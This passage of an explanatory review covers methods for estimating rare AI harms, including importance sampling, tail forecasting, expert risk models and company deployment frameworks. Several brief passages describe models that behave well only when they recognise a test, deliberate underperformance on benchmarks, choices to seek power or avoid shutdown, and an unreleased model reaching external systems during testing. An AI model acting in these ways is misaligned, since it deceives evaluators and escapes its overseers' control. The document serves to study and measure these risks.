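The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the comparison model, with each harmful answer counted as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The method works only if the comparison model can give every harmful answer that the tested model can.

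In the simplest case there is only one harmful answer, which the tested model gives once in 10,000 tries and the comparison model gives half the time. Of 500 answers from the comparison model, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so together they count as 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the tested model's actual rate of harmful answers. If the evaluator had drawn the 500 answers from the tested model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all.

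Angell and colleagues make their comparison model by altering a copy of the tested model so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They keep it close to the original because the weights p(x)/q(x) vary less when the two models are similar. Their estimates from 500 to 1,000 answers per query broadly match those from 10,000 ordinary answers, so the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also used it to measure how often two of the models flattered the user or made things up in response to innocent but leading questions. The reduction in answers needed was largest where those failures were rarest.

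Importance sampling is unbiased, but a typical estimate can still be too low. Suppose the tested model gives a second kind of harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the comparison model gives it with a probability of 1 in a million. A sample of 500 answers from the comparison model will almost always miss it. In about 1 in 2,000 such samples, it will appear with a weight of 50 and raise the estimated risk to 10%. Estimates from a short record of heavy-tailed accidents have the same problem.

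The comparison with 10,000 ordinary answers can't validate the smallest estimates. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimate Phi-4's risk at 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling and more precise than a fallible judge can support. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models without the developer's help.

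Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a larger saving on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. They blend the model with a less safe version of itself in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, and they extend that line to estimate the original's rate.

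To test the method, Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to pick out those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test only measures whether the requests are ranked correctly, so the estimated probabilities could still be far off. Pernice and Aranguri also warn that the straight line is something they observed and may not hold elsewhere.

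### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A precise risk estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk of similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 of their requests 25 times without changing its meaning. Phi-4's estimated risk was about 1 in a million for a request about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 19% for the riskiest rewording. Evaluators therefore need the distribution of risks across queries, including ones nobody has tried.

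Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the far end of that distribution from a small test. Let Q(n) be the risk that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the risk to expect from the worst of n queries. Drawing on extreme value theory, they assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

They choose c and k to fit the ten riskiest queries in the test and then use the formula for much larger n.

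Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 query in 100 has a risk of a harmful answer above 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the queries are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, 1 query in 10,000 has a risk above 10⁻², and 1 in 100,000 has a risk above 10⁻¹. The test probably produced no harmful answers, but the forecast is that wide use will include queries that the model answers harmfully about one time in ten. Small differences in the test results change the forecast. If the second figure had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast risk for 1 query in 100,000 would have been about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 10.

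In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Anthropic models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the share of queries above a given risk, and the chance of at least one harmful output if each query gets one answer, in deployments of up to 500,000 queries. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to the transformed risks of all the test queries, whereas their own method used only the ten highest. The table gives their average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

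| Quantity forecast | Typical error, fit to the ten riskiest queries | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a given risk | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The bell curve does badly because the many ordinary queries determine its shape. It underestimated the worst query's risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fit to the riskiest queries. Forecasts from the second fit were within a factor of ten of the worst query's actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. Its average error was a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Most of those misses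 probably involved risks too small to matter much, since the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

These figures mostly concern the probability that a model outputs one fixed sentence containing dangerous information, which researchers can calculate exactly without sampling. A real user could get the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query's risk would exceed 50%.

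They also tried the method on undesirable choices by the model itself. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company gives a model it uses as an assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points on the questions for which a developer would need a forecast, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. The bell curve's average error on those questions was 18 points.

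Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, a summary for general readers, concludes that ordinary tests before release are much less useful when a single failure could be catastrophic. The forecasts improve on such tests, but Jones and colleagues checked them only up to hundreds of thousands of queries and assume the pattern continues to billions. They also noticed that their method tends to overestimate risks, especially when it extrapolates further. Each forecast is a single number without an uncertainty estimate, which they list as future work.

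Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on their 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but they appear to have split the rewordings individually. If so, nearly every request in the 70% had a rewording of the same question in the 30%, which would have made its risk much easier to predict.

### Ranking models by their worst answers

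Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, measure severity instead of the frequency of rare outputs. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, with one answer per prompt. Three language models judged each answer for four kinds of harm: bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information. For each answer, the four scores combine into

L = −log[(1 − bias)(1 − unfairness)(1 − ethics)(1 − unreliability)]

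where each score runs from 0 to 1. Abhishek and colleagues then compare the models by the mean of L and by its CVaR, the average over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 of them. Multiplying the CVaR by 0.05 and dividing by the mean gives the last column.

| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of the mean from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
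| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

The two rankings are identical except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and their confidence intervals overlap on both measures. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth either way, although Abhishek and colleagues give them as an example of a decision that the tail would change. Their results also contain no pair of models with similar averages that differ more than twofold in the tail, which they claim can happen. The mean separates the models more than the CVaR does, since the highest mean is 14 times the lowest, compared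 with 5 times for the CVaR.

On this evidence, someone choosing among these models could have used the mean, but the distribution is more useful to developers who want to improve one. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean score comes from about 45 prompts, so its developers could concentrate on those. The same approach would remove less than a fifth of the score for Llama 3.1 405B, whose problems are spread more evenly.

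The scoring method weakens any conclusion about how much the models differ. Abhishek and colleagues say that only the order of their scores is meaningful, but both a mean and a CVaR depend on the distances between scores. The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, so a combined harm of 0.9 becomes 2.3 and one of 0.99 becomes 4.6. Without the logarithm, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B swap places when ranked by CVaR. The choice of judges mattered less, since leaving out any one of the three reversed the order of at most 3 of the 55 pairs of models. However, one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the model with the best score. A model can also score well by refusing to answer.

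SHARP uses one answer per prompt, so its tail consists of difficult prompts. It would almost certainly miss an answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries, the kind of failure that Angell and colleagues looked for.

### Estimating a failure that nobody can find

All of these methods need some harmful outputs to work with, even if only from a less safe model. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, had earlier proposed a method that needs none. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. Testers may search for years without finding a project description that leads to such a suggestion, even though one exists. The researchers therefore want to calculate the probability of a harmful suggestion from the network's internal structure.

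In their example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If the analysts find that each is too large 1% of the time and treat the 20 as independent, they will estimate the probability of a catastrophe as 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate has the same weakness as the reactor calculation for two cooling systems. If a shared cause makes all 20 too large together once in a million times, the estimate is too low by 34 orders of magnitude. One of the Center's proposed methods tracks how the quantities in each layer of the network vary together, which would account for some shared causes but not all.

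The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the first proper comparison of methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Wu and Hilton used very small language models that always choose the most likely next word, so only the inputs were random. Each method estimated how often a model would produce a particular word, or piece of a word, with a true probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each could use about as much computation as running the model 65,000 times. Importance sampling, here with altered inputs, gave the best estimates. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity came second, and ordinary sampling came last because the word almost never appeared in the samples. The Center admitted that its methods had not yet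 done better than importance sampling.

The Center still prefers to work on internal methods because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a single bad input. Its example is a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

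Progress since then has been slow. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the group took up the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), its researchers achieved this for simple, wide networks with random weights. But the Center's post about the result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, says that handling trained networks is essential for any practical use. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, and according to the Center's *AlgZoo*, just matching random sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

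### From test queries to real use

To turn a query-level risk into a rate of harm in real use, an evaluator has to know how often people send such queries. If 1 real query in 10,000 resembled the StrongREJECT requests, and a model responded harmfully to those 1% of the time, the overall rate would be 1 in a million. That rate depends equally on both numbers, but none of these experiments measures how often people send such queries. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating ordinary users to estimate how often failures would occur in practice.

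A judge's flags also become less reliable as failures become rarer. When 1 answer in a million is harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 10,000 raises about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Importance sampling doesn't help, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, whether or not the judge is right. An evaluator can have people check the flagged answers, but that won't reveal the harmful ones the judge missed.

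Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses, but people who want a harmful answer reuse queries that work and may share them. A query that appears once in a million random draws can become common within a day of being posted online. The average failure rate in a test then no longer predicts the number of failures in use, and the risk from the worst query that attackers can find matters more. Evaluators can search for such queries too, but Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures that would never occur in use and miss others that would.

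A model might also behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model would act harmfully in 1 real task out of 100 but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it mistakes 1 test in 10,000 for real use. Its failure rate in tests would be 1 in a million, which is 10,000 times too low. Forecasting from more test queries wouldn't correct this, because they are all tests. The Alignment Research Center suggests that the model's occasional mistakes could be useful. A model with no harmful intentions would hardly ever take a complicated catastrophic action by accident, so even a tiny probability of one in tests could expose a model that was only pretending to be safe. This would require an estimate sensitive enough to detect that probability and a judge able to recognise the action.

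The hardest case is an *agent*, a model that carries out a long task by taking many actions. If each step has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in a 500-step run is about 0.5%. The steps often won't be independent, since one bad decision can lead to others. Harmful actions may then be concentrated in a few runs, which the average number per run would not show.

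Angell and colleagues outline how to extend importance sampling to conversations with several turns, but leave testing it for later. The weights for the turns multiply, which makes the estimate much less stable. If the weight at each turn can be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, the weight for 20 turns can be off by a factor of about a million. Pernice and Aranguri expect that their straight-line method would work for any test with a pass or fail result, including one with several turns, but they tried it only on single requests. A pass or fail result would also not distinguish a run that deletes one file from a run that shuts down a hospital's computers. To draw an exceedance curve for agents, evaluators would have to record how much damage each run did, and none of these studies does so.

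## Expert estimates of the harm AI could do

The damage from a language model's harmful answers depends on how many people want to cause harm, how often they try and how well their targets defend themselves. There are few records of attacks that used AI, so analysts ask experts to estimate these factors and calculate the harm from the estimates, much as reactor engineers did for accidents that had never happened.

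### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, has published a method for doing this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, such as a criminal gang that encrypts a small company's files and demands a ransom.
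2. Split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and an expert reviewer.
4. Pick an indicator of AI ability for each factor, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones.
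6. Fit a distribution to each answer, draw a random value for every factor and multiply the values. Many repetitions give a distribution of total harm.

With invented numbers, a ransomware scenario might look like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
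| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $50 million |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but expected damage rises two and a half times. An attack's chance of success is also a product of the chances of completing each stage, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and gaining administrator privileges. If an attack has five stages and each works 70% of the time, 17% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each stage's success rate to 80%, 33% of attacks succeed.

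For each factor, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. This format is meant to reduce the overconfidence that makes experts' ranges too narrow in many fields.

The team also tested its review of the no-AI baseline. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. He disputed all three. For example, the team had raised the chance of an intruder running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. But they had warned him that some numbers might be false, and their own notes described the source material for these estimates as weak. The test shows that an expert can spot a badly wrong number, but not that the original numbers are right.

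### Nine models of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates, with ranges and written reasons. They then discussed their disagreements online and made all the estimates again, but they did not have to agree. Not all the experts were careful. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and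 another gave the same estimates for a factor at every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented security experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible values. Human and simulated experts both estimated the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in some places more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The human distribution was also so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, that happens only when the 95th percentile is more than about nine times the median. Using simulated experts for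 eight of the nine scenarios has therefore probably made the totals too low and the tails too thin. Murray and colleagues accept that the totals may be systematically too low.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected yearly damage. An AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. Phishing showed the largest increase with current systems, but that result needs particular caution because neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people.

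Expected damage fell in the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled hackers. Murray and colleagues found that expected damage also fell partly because the simulated experts replaced some very lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones.

The arithmetic shows how much that can matter. For quantities, the team fits a distribution whose mean is

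(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

Suppose that without AI the damage per attack has a minimum of zero, a most likely value of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million, so the mean is $4 million. With AI, the simulated experts raise the most likely value to $1.2 million but give a range of $0.5 million to $3 million, so the mean is about $1.4 million. The most likely value rises by 20%, but the mean falls by about 65%, only because the new estimate leaves out the tail.

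### A distribution of averages

Although the method produces distributions, the cyber report gives total risk as expected yearly damage in dollars. Its main comparisons show the mean and the middle half of the distribution, a range that leaves out the worst quarter of outcomes.

In a separate analysis of the whole spread of estimates, the distribution grows wider and flatter as AI ability increases in almost every scenario. The human experts' distribution also becomes heavier-tailed, which makes sense when they are judging abilities nobody has seen yet. The simulated experts show no such pattern, and they were least uncertain about current systems. All four factors contribute to the uncertainty to a similar degree, so better data on one of them would not remove most of it.

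These distributions describe uncertainty about the *average* yearly damage, so even they do not show how bad a single year could be. For system B with an uncertain accident rate, the method would give an expected harm of probably $100,000 a year and possibly $10 million, but the result would not include the $10 billion cost of its accident. An evaluator could use such a distribution to estimate the probability that *expected* damage exceeds $1 billion a year, but not the probability that *actual* damage does. Murray and colleagues give both kinds of claim as examples of what their method is for, but the second would need another layer of simulation for chance events, which they list as a possible extension.

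The distribution Murray and colleagues chose for quantities also cuts off the tail. Even at its most skewed, its maximum is only about 2.2 times its 95th percentile. By comparison, a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is 10 times its median has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 7.6 times that 95th percentile. Murray and colleagues think that the damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that experts can't easily judge extreme events by intuition. They would model the tail separately, and note that decision makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given amount of harm to an expected value.

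The simulation also does not directly model the possibility that the factors rise together. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably try them. Suppose each of four factors is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If the factors are independent, their product averages 16 and has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching its maximum of 81. If they always move together, the product averages 41 and has a 1 in 2 chance of reaching 81. The simulation captures some of this effect because it draws all the factors from one expert at a time, and an expert who expects many attackers may also expect more successes.

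Other simplifications raise the estimates. The models assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders do not respond with new measures. Nobody knows whether these assumptions raise the estimates more than the missing tails lower them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and recommend using the results to compare options, such as which stages of an attack to defend first.

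### Estimates in bands

One way to handle such uncertain numbers is to use broad bands instead of precise estimates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands that each span about an order of magnitude. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can with a power grid. An AI system may also find new ways to fail, and Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

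Assessors using their framework start from the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They trace how each of these could lead to harm in society, write down their evidence and assumptions, and enter their estimates in a workbook that produces a report card. Murray and colleagues describe the suggested likelihood as a product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If the first lies between 10% and 100% and each of the others between 1% and 10%, the product lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. This range spans a factor of 1,000, compared with 10 for each input, though the true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges.

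A range like that is awkward to use, but it shows how little the assessors know. Separate bands for likelihood and severity would also distinguish system A's frequent small accidents from system B's rare enormous one. But the framework then combines likelihood and severity into ten levels of risk. If two combinations receive the same level, a reader who sees only the level can't tell them apart, just as a reader who sees only a mean couldn't. Wide bands can also hide changes. In the ransomware example, a rise from $20 million to $50 million a year could easily stay within one band.

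### Scenario writers and underwriters

Estimates, whether exact numbers or bands, cover only the catastrophes that someone has listed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that institutions continuously invent scenarios not yet listed and have insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely only on past events tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst one so far.

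Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an existing exercise under American terrorism insurance law. In 2024, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specified the amount of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. Under the proposal, teams would describe imaginary AI catastrophes in similar detail. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars.

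The underwriters would work independently of the writers. They would estimate each story's probability over a given period and the loss if it happened. A coordinating body would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the updated risk and commission the next story.

Suppose the underwriters assess three scenarios:

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
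|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Second | 1 in 1,000 | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Third | 1 in 10,000 | $500 billion | $50 million |

The expected loss is $80 million a year. If nobody had thought of the third scenario, the estimate would have been $30 million a year, and the largest loss on the exceedance curve would have been $20 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to curb excessive pessimism, because a vaguely feared outcome may look less likely once someone has to write out each event that leads to it.

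Detail in a story makes the loss easier to estimate but the probability harder to interpret. If a story contains five independent details and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, the exact story has a probability of 1 in 100,000, even if some similar attack is quite likely. The underwriters therefore need to know which class of events the story represents, as Kaplan and Garrick's "pipe break" stood for breaks of many sizes. The Atlanta exercise mostly avoids this problem because it involves estimating losses but not a probability.

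The mathematical version of the proposal also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite. An insurer can ensure this by capping payouts. For society as a whole, the assumption excludes the distributions with the heaviest tails, such as the one that fits the costs of nuclear accidents if no maximum loss is set.

### One dissenter among ten

The method used to combine experts' estimates determines how much the extreme ones count. Suppose nine forecasters put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is (9 × 0.1% + 20%) ÷ 10, or about 2.1%. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $10 million a year using the median and $209 million using the mean.

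A compromise is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability. The table shows how the combined probability changes as more forecasters join the dissenter.

| Forecasters out of ten who say 20% | Median | Geometric mean of the odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
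| 5 | 10% | 1.6% | 10% |

The argument for using the mean is that if a decision maker can't tell which forecaster is right and gives each a 1 in 10 chance, the rules of probability give 2.1%. Averaging a family of exceedance curves uses the same calculation. The dissenter might also have noticed something that the others missed, such as a shared cause of failure.

But a single careless answer can greatly change the mean. If the dissenter meant to write 0.2%, the mean should have been 0.11%, and the mistake made it 19 times too high. Someone who wants to influence policy could distort the mean in the same way on purpose. Neither would have much effect on the median, which is a fair description of what a typical forecaster thinks. However, even a large minority can have no effect on the median. Four forecasters out of ten can say 20% without changing it, but a fifth doing so raises it a hundredfold.

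The geometric mean suits people who think in ratios, because it treats an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low almost symmetrically when probabilities are small. A dissenting forecast affects the result without dominating it. However, if one of ten forecasters answers exactly zero, the result is zero regardless of the other nine answers.

The mean is the best starting point for calculating expected harm, because the median leaves out the possibility that matters most. The dissenting expert's answer may be careless, which is a reason to ask for an explanation before accepting it, but not to discard it automatically. Publishing all ten answers would let readers combine them however they prefer.

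In SaferAI's procedure, Murray and colleagues show experts the median estimate during their discussion, to limit the effect of outliers. In the final simulation, they instead pick an expert at random for each draw. That amounts to averaging the experts' probabilities, so a dissenter's view stays in the distribution.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar gap between median and mean. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them and asked for the probability of future AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Since half of the respondents said 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Reporting only the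 median would hide how worried that half is, but the mean is also misleading on its own because it is more than three times the typical answer.

The answers also depend on the question. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace 2023) reports that respondents to the group's 2022 survey divided 100% among five kinds of long-term outcome from advanced AI, and the median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. In the same survey, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by humans failing to control AI was 10%, while the median for human extinction from AI in general was only 5%, even though the first question was narrower (Grace 2022). Different people answered the two questions, and Grace suggests that the true median may lie close to the boundary between 5% and 10%, two round numbers that respondents favour. If so, the difference between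 a 5% and a 10% median means very little.

Survey averages also depend on who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined AI Impacts' invitation to its 2023 survey because he thought the questions took an existential threat for granted. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 invited researchers took part. If sceptics like him declined more often than others, the averages are too high, but worried researchers may also have had reasons not to answer. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, a more extreme case of self-selection, gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly modified version of the extinction question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

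An evaluator could not use the 5% or the 16.2% in a calculation for a particular AI system, because the question does not specify a system or a deadline, and it combines extinction with a permanent loss of power that people might survive. The answers measure how concerned researchers are about the technology as a whole.

### What could prove an estimate wrong

Explicit expert estimates are useful even if nobody trusts the total, because they make disagreements easier to locate. Two people who argue about whether AI makes cybercrime "significantly" worse may find that they agree on the number of attackers and differ only on the damage per attack. They can then look for evidence about the damage.

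Agreement among the experts is weak evidence that they are right, because SaferAI's nine experts saw the same baseline, the same benchmark tasks and one another's arguments, and the five simulated experts were all the same language model. Murray and colleagues checked whether each human expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as someone aware of being an outlier should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts made little allowance for disagreement. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the group's average was correct.

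If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, its benchmark score will be too low, and so will every estimate that depends on the score. This error could affect every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, once included, would outweigh every other uncertain number in their models.

Estimates of harm from common attacks can be tested. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before studies that compare people's performance with and without AI. One of their models also predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal gang will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data, enough for security companies to notice. This prediction would still be hard to test because criminals and victims hide much of what happens. AI ability and criminal behaviour are also both changing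 quickly, so a rise in attacks might have another cause.

For rare catastrophes, experience corrects high estimates much faster than low ones. Suppose ten years pass without a disaster after the ten forecasters give their estimates. If the dissenter's estimate of 20% a year were right, there would have been only an 11% chance of this. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on that forecast falls from 10% to about 1%, and the pooled mean falls from 2.1% to about 0.3%. But ten years without a disaster are 99% likely if the yearly chance is 0.1% and 99.9% likely if it is 0.01%, so they give almost no reason to prefer one of these estimates to the other. A forecaster who estimates 0.01% when the true chance is 0.1% could go uncorrected for centuries, or until the disaster happens.

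## Proposals for deciding whether to deploy an AI system

AI companies decide every few months whether to release a new model, but it could take centuries to find out whether an estimate of a rare catastrophe was too low. So far, they have mostly based these decisions on what the model can do, not on an estimate of the harm it could cause.

### How companies decide now

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July lists capability thresholds and the safeguards for each. A model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The developer should then make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "significantly", and the numbers that do appear in its thresholds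 describe capability. For example, Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess overall risk and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. An overall risk assessment is closer than a capability threshold to an estimate of harm, but outsiders can check it only to the extent that it states probabilities and amounts of harm.

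OpenAI uses capability levels such as "High" and "Critical", which are defined in its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company began rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month later, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national regulation that would also be "capability-based" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

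Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has capability thresholds, and its 2025 version adds safety cases for some risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that DeepMind used safety cases to set targets for its safeguards. Engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets a target set beforehand. If the safety case also sets the target, the developer can choose one that the system already meets.

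Some researchers want a safety case to show that the probability of catastrophe is below an acceptable level for as long as the model is in use. But a safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has identified, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led review, that it may create a false sense of safety.

Developers could also be required to make a safety case before they continue training a model. A rule that applies only to releases would come too late to prevent an accident like OpenAI's, which happened inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because nobody knows exactly what the finished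 model will be able to do. The developer would have to renew it as training went on.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring estimates of harm. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, companies that follow the Code must estimate the risk, compare it with criteria for what is acceptable and justify going ahead. If the risk is too high, they must add safeguards, halt the release or withdraw the model. The Code allows companies to express the estimate as a probability distribution of harm but doesn't require it. They can also use a score or a grid of likelihood and severity. For example, a company can rate a risk as "unlikely" and "high impact", or give a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.

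Under the Code, companies must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often omit this margin.

### Setting limits on harm

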